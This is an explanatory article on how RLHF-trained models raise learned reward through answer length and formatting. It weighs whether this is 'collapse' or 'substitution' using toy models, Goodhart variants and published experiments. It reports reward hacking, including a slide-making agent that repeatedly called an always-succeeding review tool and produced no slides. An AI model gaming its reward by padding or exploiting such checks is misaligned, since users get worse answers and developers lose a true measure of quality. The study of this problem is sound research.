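# Length and formatting exploitation in RLHF, and whether it is a case of collapse

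## How can a model raise its reward without writing better answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will choose. The language model is then trained to write answers that this network scores highly. Developers use RLHF because good answers are hard to define with a rule but fairly easy to recognise.

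Models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it, and chat models now format much of their writing with headings, bullet points, bold text and occasional emojis. Some of this helps the reader. But training raises a predicted score, and a longer or more heavily formatted answer can score higher without being more useful. *Length exploitation* means raising the score mainly by changing the length of responses, with little change in their quality. *Formatting exploitation* means doing the same with lists, bold text, headings, links or emojis.

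### Learning a score from comparisons

A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, is more likely to continue a question than to answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the place of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, produced two sentences on Bush and his terms of office and stopped. The later stages therefore don't lengthen every output, since in this example they reduced the rambling.

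The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT and that became standard. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations.

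The contractors then produced the preference data by ranking four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking splits into pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer (nine answers make 36 pairs). The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of these judgements depend on who makes them.

These pairs train the reward model. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, but in place of the layer that outputs words it has one that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. To connect that number to human choices, researchers normally use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

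$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ averaged over the pairs. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

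Preference data records which answer a labeller chose, but not why. If the chosen answer was both more accurate and twice as long, a score that tracks accuracy, length or a mixture of the two would fit the data. Many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the data can make a spurious feature indistinguishable from one that matters. The score is therefore a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for quality. Reward models in the InstructGPT work predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time.

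### What the training maximises

In the last stage the language model goes by the name of policy, since reinforcement learning treats it as a distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training changes this distribution, $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

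The first term is the average proxy reward. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far the policy's distribution is from that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model that training started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and also stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

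The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

In this formula, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Quality affects the result only through $r$. If an excellent answer is a thousand times rarer in the starting model than a merely wordy one, it needs about $6.9\beta$ more reward (the natural logarithm of 1,000, times $\beta$) to become equally common. Wordiness that the starting model already shows now and then needs much less extra reward to become common.

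### Four ways of pushing the score up

Researchers have several methods for raising the proxy reward, and the experiments on length use four of them.

The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The policy writes N responses, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting distance from the original policy as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 6 for N = 1,000.

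In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. Each update changes the policy to make the words of better-than-expected responses more probable. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a clipping rule that removes any incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one update, because larger changes often ruined training.

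Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, used groups of 64. GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward of a response as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula is applied to two responses to the same prompt. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected pairs, with its own log-probabilities acting as an implicit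 reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this family over-optimise too, so removing the separate reward model apparently does not solve the problem.

### One question, two answers

Take the question "How many days are there in a leap year?" A model might answer:

> 366. February has 29 days instead of 28.

Or it might answer:

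> **Understanding leap years** 📅
>
> - **Total days:** a leap year has **366 days**.
> - **Compared with an ordinary year:** an ordinary year has 365 days, so a leap year is exactly one day longer.
> - **Where the extra day goes:** the extra day falls in February, which has 29 days instead of the usual 28.
>
> **In short:** a leap year has 366 days.

Both answers are correct, and the second adds nothing useful for the asker. Suppose a reward model scores the short answer 1.2 and the padded one 2.0. These scores are invented, as are all the figures derived from them below. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.8 gap corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that people would choose the padded answer.

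Suppose also that the supervised model writes the short answer 90% of the time and the padded one 10% of the time. The exact solution raises the padded answer's share to 45% with $\beta = 0.4$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.2$. In the second case the average reward rises from 1.28 to 1.89, which looks like progress on a training curve, but the answers are no more informative than before. Best-of-N sampling has much the same effect without training. With sixteen samples, there is about an 81% chance that at least one is padded, in which case best-of-N selects a padded answer.

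GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which removes their scale. When every answer in a group is correct and only the padding varies, training therefore reinforces the padded answers just as strongly whether their rewards are higher by 0.08 or by 0.8.

The KL penalty slows all these ways of raising reward but doesn't distinguish between them. It penalises distance from the starting model, and padded answers are often close to what that model would already write. Gao and colleagues warn that small, well-aimed changes can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. In their own PPO runs, the penalty acted much like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, runs with the penalty had no higher real quality than runs without it, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

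### When longer is better

Longer answers can be better. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. The first is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second has headings and bullets and is several times as long, but it also covers morning light, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a clinician. Many people would benefit more from the second. Lambert also describes preference training as largely a matter of style, so the developers may have wanted a change in layout.

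In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the reward gain in two of three settings to length, but they also grant that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since longer answers may carry more information. Lamparth and colleagues likewise treat spurious features as partly informative about quality. However, Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes. A rise in average length alone therefore can't show whether answers have become more informative or just longer.

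A direct measure of quality alongside the proxy would settle the matter, but collecting enough human labels is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs it had labelled, then optimised policies against these proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the pattern: for a KL budget $K$, true reward grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$ up to some point and declines beyond it. The experiment is limited as evidence about length because the gold model is itself a reward model, and any bias it had toward long answers would have counted as quality.

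Gao and colleagues also work through a toy case in which the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses for a high proxy score then raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has four times the variance of quality, a fifth of the expected gain in proxy score comes from better quality. Quality keeps rising in this toy case, but the measured gold scores eventually fell, so some other effect must have been involved. Length also fits the assumption of independent noise poorly, because it is related to quality.

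Still, the toy case makes clear that a large share of wasted gain and a complete loss of interest in quality are different conditions. The leap-year question can separate them if wrong answers join the comparison. Here are two imaginary reward models, again with invented scores:

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct, padded | 2.0 | 2.0 |
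| Wrong, short | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, padded | −0.7 | 2.0 |

A and B both give padding a bonus of 0.8, so a policy trained on either would grow wordier. Under A, a correct answer earns 2.7 points, more than three times the bonus for padding. A policy trained on A may lengthen its answers only because it already gets the easy questions right and padding is the one way it can still raise its reward. Under B, correctness earns nothing, so a padded wrong answer scores as high as a padded correct one.

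The two correct answers alone, or the average length over training alone, would not distinguish A from B. B would be a collapse, because quality would no longer affect the score at all, while A keeps every incentive for quality and adds an easier way to raise the reward. The question is which one describes the reward models and policies that people have actually trained.

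## What is the collapse model, and how can it be tested?

Researchers already use the word *collapse* for a failure in self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from unlabelled images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies, or views, of the same image, such as two different crops with changed colours. Researchers hope this teaches the network to represent what the picture shows, since both views share that content.

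However, a network can make the embeddings match without using the images. If it gives every image the same list of numbers, any two views match exactly and the loss (the error that training minimises) is zero, its lowest possible value. A cat and a lorry then have the same embedding, so the embeddings can't be used to tell them apart.

### A perfect score with nothing learned

A one-number example has the same structure. Let each image be a single number $x$, and let the network be $f(x) = wx$, with one adjustable weight $w$. If two views of an image have the values 1.0 and 1.2, the squared difference between their embeddings is

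$$(1.0w - 1.2w)^2 = 0.04w^2.$$

The loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where the output is always 0. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts $w$ to reduce the loss, easily approaches this minimum. With a learning rate of 1, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.92, so a hundred steps take it from 1 to about 0.0002, and the loss falls from 0.04 to about two billionths.

Suppose a different image has the value 3.0. Its embedding is $2w$ away from the first view's, and this distance shrinks by the same factor as the distance between the two views. The network therefore gets no better at telling the images apart during the descent, and at $w = 0$ it can't tell them apart at all.

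Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, observed a similar decline in real networks. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, updating the embeddings of both the images and the class labels. A constant embedding again gives zero loss, but accuracy is then at chance, or 10% for ten equally common classes. In both experiments, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling.

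Yao and colleagues also worked out a simplified model of this process, in which collapse doesn't happen if the network can classify every image correctly. Training may therefore never reach a useless solution, even when one with a perfect score exists. But a small fraction of images that the network can't classify consistently is enough to start a slow collapse after the early gains.

### Blocking the useless solution

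One remedy is to change the loss. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add a penalty that applies when an embedding coordinate varies too little across a batch of images. For each coordinate the penalty is $\max(0, 1 - S)$, where $S$ is the standard deviation across the batch. If the images in the one-number example have a standard deviation of 1, their embeddings have a standard deviation of $|w|$. Giving the two terms equal weight makes the loss

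$$0.04w^2 + \max(0,\, 1 - |w|).$$

This is 1 at $w = 0$ but 0.04 at $w = 1$, so the minimum is no longer at the constant output. VICReg also has a term that discourages coordinates from duplicating each other, because a network could otherwise vary every coordinate and still store only one piece of information. A simple classifier using VICReg embeddings reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 76.5% for a network trained with labels from the start.

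Another remedy, stop-gradient, keeps the same loss but changes the updates. Each update treats one of the two embeddings as a fixed target and moves only the other towards it. In the one-number example, this would only halve the speed at which $w$ shrinks. Yao and colleagues combined it with a small extra layer that transforms an embedding before the comparison. Accuracy then settled at a high level and the classes stayed apart, although the final loss was higher than without stop-gradient. These were single runs of 200 passes through the data, and Yao and colleagues warn that training can still occasionally collapse.

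If a remedy for collapse improves performance, that is also evidence that collapse was the problem. *SVMax* (Taha, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to find other photographs of the same product, with and without a term that spreads the embeddings over many directions. With one common loss and a high learning rate, which makes collapse more likely, the closest match was correct 18.2% of the time without the term and 61.8% with it. With another loss, the network scored 72.0% without the term, and adding it did not help (71.5% with a small weight on the term and 63.8% with a larger one). The large improvement in the first case suggests that collapse had been lowering the network's accuracy.

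### Five tests

The image example suggests five tests for collapse. They describe the features of this example in terms that also apply to other kinds of training, and don't come from a published definition. The *intended degree of freedom* is the quantity the designer wanted the optimiser to change. In self-supervised learning this is how well the embeddings distinguish images, and in RLHF it is the quality of the answers.

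1. The optimiser can change some factor other than the intended degree of freedom.
2. Some setting of that factor satisfies the metric, whatever the intended quantity does.
3. At that setting, the score no longer responds to the intended quantity.
4. As the optimiser approaches that setting, the intended quantity stalls or falls to its floor.
5. Ruling out that setting makes the intended quantity improve again.

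In self-supervised learning, the factor is the overall spread of the embeddings and the setting is zero spread. In RLHF, the factor could be answer length, and the setting could be extremely long, or extremely short if training penalises length.

The later tests rule out both imaginary reward models from the leap-year example as cases of collapse. Model A fails tests 2 and 3 because it still rewards correctness in padded answers. Model B ignores correctness, which matches the basic idea of collapse, but it fails test 5 because banning padding would not make it reward correctness. It doesn't measure correctness in short answers either.

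A reward model could pass all five tests by scoring short answers as A does (1.2 if correct, −1.5 if wrong) and giving every padded answer 2.0. Correctness would then affect the reward only for short answers, so a policy could pad its answers and be rewarded even when they were wrong. Banning padding would restore the incentive to be correct.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a language-model agent that came close to this. It was trained with GRPO and no KL penalty to make slide presentations using a set of tools. Each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01, and the tool for reviewing slides always reported success. By checkpoint 1,000 the agent called this tool on all 35 of its turns and made no slides. Its training reward had risen from about −1.0 to around −0.1, but its overall score in evaluation was 0.0. Because there were no slides to assess, slide quality could not affect the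 reward.

A policy can also stop learning while the reward still depends on quality. *COPO* (2025) explains how this happens when training rewards both correct format and correct answers. The format is easier, so the policy learns it first. Soon every response in a group has the right format and a wrong answer, so their rewards are equal and GRPO has no learning signal. But a correct answer would still get a higher reward if the policy produced one, so test 3 fails.

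The word "collapse" has other meanings in this field. In *mode collapse*, a policy's outputs become much less varied, as when the slide agent used a single tool. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses *reward collapse* for a related problem in DPO, where the policy concentrates on a narrow set of safe but unhelpful responses. A policy can lose variety while its reward still depends on quality, so losing variety is not enough to pass the five tests.

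### When the score leaves something out

The fourth test is whether the intended quantity stalls or falls to its floor. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that it must fall to its floor under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of these attributes. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

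Their Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

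One of their examples is a content recommendation system. The person values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no value can fall below 0. The total might first climb from 16 to 20, when all four values equal 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a total of only about 14.1.

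Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Someone who cared little about diversity might also choose to give it up. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

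Theorem 1 applies more naturally to the reader's time than to answer quality, because applying it to quality would require showing that the reward model omits quality altogether. If a reward model doesn't account for reading time, and saving the reader time competes with things that raise the score, the theorem suggests that training will increase reading time as much as possible.

Including an attribute in the proxy doesn't guarantee that it will be preserved either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that count everything a person values but weigh the trade-offs differently. In one example, a restaurant agent's score rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weightings, the agent gets its best score by buying cheap ingredients, serving as many meals as possible and giving up satisfaction completely.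 Whether this extreme is possible depends on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are feasible. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but make no claim about how often training would produce one.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) gives a geometric reason for such extremes. In the paper's small simulated environments, the average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and a linear function always has a maximum at a corner. As optimisation moves along the sides towards that corner, the true reward can start to fall. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered many environments and randomly generated rewards.

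### Gaining reward through an easier feature

The rival to collapse is *substitution*, in which a policy gains reward through an easier feature while the intended one still counts. A model with two inputs shows how lopsided the result can be. Let $q$ be the rise in the average quality of answers during training and $l$ the rise in their average length, each in suitable units. Suppose that training maximises

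$$aq + bl - \beta\left(\frac{q^2}{2c_q} + \frac{l^2}{2c_l}\right).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the rewards for one unit of quality and one unit of length. The term in brackets is the KL divergence from the starting model if quality and length are independent and normally distributed in that model's answers, with variances $c_q$ and $c_l$. If $c_q$ is small, the starting model's answers differ little in quality, so a large improvement would move the policy far from what the starting model writes.

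Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best values:

$$q = \frac{a c_q}{\beta}, \qquad l = \frac{b c_l}{\beta}.$$

With $a = b = \beta = 1$, $c_q = 0.02$ and $c_l = 0.98$, quality rises by 0.02 and length by 0.98, so length supplies 98% of the gain in reward. But a unit of quality adds as much reward as a unit of length. If the designer removes the reward for length by setting $b$ to 0, quality still rises by 0.02, so rewarding length did not reduce the gain in quality. Halving $\beta$ doubles both gains. A large share of the gain coming from length, as Singhal and colleagues measured in some settings, therefore doesn't establish a collapse.

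Changing the assumptions can make substitution look much more like collapse. The table gives the change in quality with and without a reward for length, for the same $a$, $c_q$ and $c_l$.

| Version of the model | Change in quality with $b = 1$ | Change in quality with $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\beta$, as above | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fixed KL budget of 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Fixed $\beta$, correlation of +0.2 between quality and length | 0.048 | 0.02 |
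| Fixed $\beta$, correlation of −0.2 between quality and length | −0.008 | 0.02 |
| Linear costs, $q/c_q + l/c_l \le 1$ | 0 | 0.02 |

A fixed KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, and making responses longer uses up most of that budget. Removing the reward for length lets quality rise about seven times as much. That looks like a positive result on test 5 (blocking the factor restores progress), although quality was already being rewarded before the length reward was removed.

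The correlations refer to answers from the starting model. If its longer answers tend to be slightly better, rewarding length improves quality as a side effect. If they tend to be slightly worse, quality can fall below its starting level, so a decline during training is possible under substitution too.

The last row resembles collapse most closely. Its budget constraint is linear, and a unit of quality uses 50 units of the budget while a unit of length uses only about 1.02, so the best choice is to put the whole budget into length (a corner solution). The KL penalty in the original model avoids this because it is quadratic. The first small improvement in quality adds almost nothing to the penalty, so some improvement is always worthwhile. However, real training has other limits, such as the number of updates, and these may not behave like a quadratic penalty.

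In every version, one more unit of quality would still raise the score by 1, so none of them passes test 3. Blocking length may also fail to improve quality, because a policy with a fixed KL budget can instead move toward any other feature that raises the reward, such as bold text. Moving from one easy feature to another is also substitution.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

In the two-input model, training shifts the typical answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead considers a policy that almost always answers normally but occasionally produces an answer with an extremely high proxy reward. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true utility and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether a KL penalty protects against such a policy depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

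In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the starting model gives an answer with an error of 1,000 points once in a billion attempts. Raising this to once in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.013. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, such an answer would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 500.

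Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true utility is light-tailed, it can't rise much at such a small divergence. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart* because training achieves no more true utility than the starting model had. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

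The outcome is better if the error and the utility are both light-tailed, as normal distributions are. If they are also independent and the utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero.

Catastrophic Goodhart is an extreme case of substitution. It passes test 4, since true utility stalls, but it doesn't strictly pass test 3. Because $U = V + X$, one more point of true utility still adds one point to the score, even when the error is 1,000 points.

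Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which kind of tail they have. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts by a Llama chat model as well. The scores were roughly normal for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify.

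They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

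In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality eventually fell with more optimisation, although one might expect it to keep improving if the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and utility are not independent. In one of their examples, a reward model makes large errors on ordinary answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for extremely high scores then yields ordinary answers with large errors, and the utility gain shrinks to zero.

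They also describe a policy that has a limit on its KL divergence and can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe the error is. Once the reward is large, the easiest way to make errors more severe within that limit is to let quality fall. Length could create the same kind of conflict if much longer answers were harder to keep accurate, as in the negative-correlation row of the table.

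### Where Goodhart's law fits

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of divergence between a proxy and a goal. In the *regressional* type, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, as in the toy case from Gao and colleagues. The goal still improves, so this is a form of substitution.

In the *extremal* type, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. For example, a 300-word answer may usually be better than a 100-word one, but a 3,000-word answer may be worse than both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between these two types to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can appear suddenly as optimisation gets stronger. Extremal failures could lead to collapse if a reward model could tell good answers from bad ones only at ordinary lengths.

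The *causal* type arises when someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. Gao and colleagues use length as their example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but adding words doesn't add information. Gao and colleagues expect the causal type to look much like the regressional type in experiments.

Two of the narrower cases that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish roughly match substitution and collapse. In the first, the metric depends on the goal and on another cause that nobody took into account. The two-input model has this form, with length as the other cause. In the second, an intervention fixes a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, so the metric no longer depends on the goal at all, which is what test 3 is meant to detect.

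In the *adversarial* type, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues didn't expect deliberate manipulation from the models they tested, which were too weak for it, but a policy can learn to pad its responses without manipulating the metric deliberately.

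### Where collapse and substitution differ

Collapse and substitution can both produce long answers, a rising reward and disappointing quality. The following measurements help to tell them apart.

| Measurement | If it is collapse | If it is substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for better and worse answers of equal length, at the lengths the trained policy produces (tests 2 and 3) | The rewards are the same | Better answers still score higher |
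| Quality during training, as people or an independent judge rate it (test 4) | Stalls or falls to its floor | Often rises slowly, but can stall or fall |
| Effect of weakening the KL penalty | Length moves closer to its extreme, with no lasting gain in quality | Length and quality both rise further, unless they conflict |
| Effect of blocking length (test 5) | Quality starts to improve again | Quality may change little or improve, or another feature may take over |
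| Share of the reward gain that comes from length | Close to 100% near the extreme | Anything up to nearly 100% |

Comparing answers of equal length is the most informative test, because in every version of the two-input model the reward still depends on quality. The answers must be as long as those the trained policy writes. A reward model might reliably separate good answers from bad ones at 100 words but not at 1,000, and a test on short answers would then miss the collapse.

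## Why do learned rewards favour longer answers?

Padding an answer raises a policy's reward only if the reward model scores longer answers higher. The reward model learns to do so from the preference labels it is trained on. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten common reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers written by GPT-4. Each model gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest.

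The imbalance in the labels can be quite small. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured it in the three datasets they used. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes decide which of two answers to a technical question from the Stack Exchange websites counts as better. RLCD has no labellers. A language model wrote each pair of replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the other counts as preferred.

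They then trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They sampled eight answers to each of many prompts, computed the correlation between length and reward for each prompt's answers, and averaged the correlations.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
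| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The imbalance is largest in RLCD, where no person chose between answers. A model told to be unhelpful presumably tends to write less, so labels can favour length even when no human labeller prefers long answers.

### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

A reward model's scores can have a correlation of 0.72 with length even when the labels favour the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, because correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, regardless of the size of the effect. Suppose a reward model could learn nothing about WebGPT answers except which one is longer. To predict the labels as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would give the longer answer a lead of $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23 points. That bonus is small, but nothing else would affect the score, so if the bonus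 grew in proportion to length, the correlation would be 1.

A simple formula shows what happens when the model also learns other things. Let the reward be $r = bl + s$, where $l$ is length in standard deviations, $b$ is the bonus for one standard deviation of length, and $s$ is the effect of everything else. If $s$ is unrelated to length and has standard deviation $\sigma_s$, then

$$\text{corr}(r, l) = \frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma_s^2}}.$$

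With $b = 0.23$ and $\sigma_s = 0.22$, the correlation is 0.72, as on WebGPT. If the model had learned much more about the answers, so that $\sigma_s$ was 1, the same bonus would produce a correlation of only 0.22. A strong correlation can therefore come from a small length bonus in a model that has learned little else.

In this formula, length accounts for about 52% of the variation in reward on WebGPT, 30% on Stack and 45% on RLCD (the squares of the correlations). The rest could reflect quality or just noise, so these correlations can't show whether the score has stopped responding to quality (test 3).

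### Easy examples

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in how the reward models learned. They trained each model for five passes through its data and, after each of the last four, recorded its confidence on every pair, defined as the preferred answer's score minus the other's. Most pairs had an average confidence close to zero, so the models had learned little about them.

They then grouped the pairs by the model's confidence in the preferred answer and measured how often that answer was the longer one. This share rose almost in proportion to confidence. Whether the model was confidently right or confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the highest correlation between reward and length.

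The training loss may explain why length has such an advantage. Early in training, the two answers in a pair have similar scores, so each pair has a roughly equal effect on the network. Among 1,000 WebGPT pairs, about 557 push the network towards rewarding length and 443 push against it, for a net effect of 114 pairs. Accuracy or clear reasoning may decide more pairs than that, but each looks different from one question to the next, so the network has a harder time finding what the pairs have in common.

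Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy examples may have a disproportionate influence on training. When they removed the low-confidence pairs and trained on the rest, the distribution of confidence kept its shape, which fits this account. They also trained on only the low-confidence pairs, roughly half of the data. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, and accuracy fell on all three. If the easy pairs were the whole cause, removing them should have weakened the correlation far more on WebGPT. Length seems to be the easiest pattern to learn from the harder pairs too.

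A larger, 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, so size was probably not the main limit. The objective made more difference. A reward model trained on harmlessness judgements had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Declining to answer is often both short and harmless, so the easy pattern in that dataset favours shorter answers.

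### Balancing the data by length

If imbalanced labels cause the bias, balancing them should remove it. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if it was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300 at random. After this, the length difference alone no longer predicts the label.

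They also tried adding data. Each new pair marked an answer that labellers had rejected as better than a good answer to a different question. The reward model could get these pairs right by checking whether the answer addressed the question. Since rejected answers tend to be shorter, the new pairs probably also favoured shorter answers slightly, although they did not design the method to target length.

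| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing almost eliminated the reward model's ability to predict human choices. The balanced model's accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only two standard errors above guessing. It should lose some accuracy if the test pairs still favour longer answers, because it can't exploit that imbalance. Balancing also discards data, but probably not enough to explain the drop, since WebGPT's labels were only mildly imbalanced.

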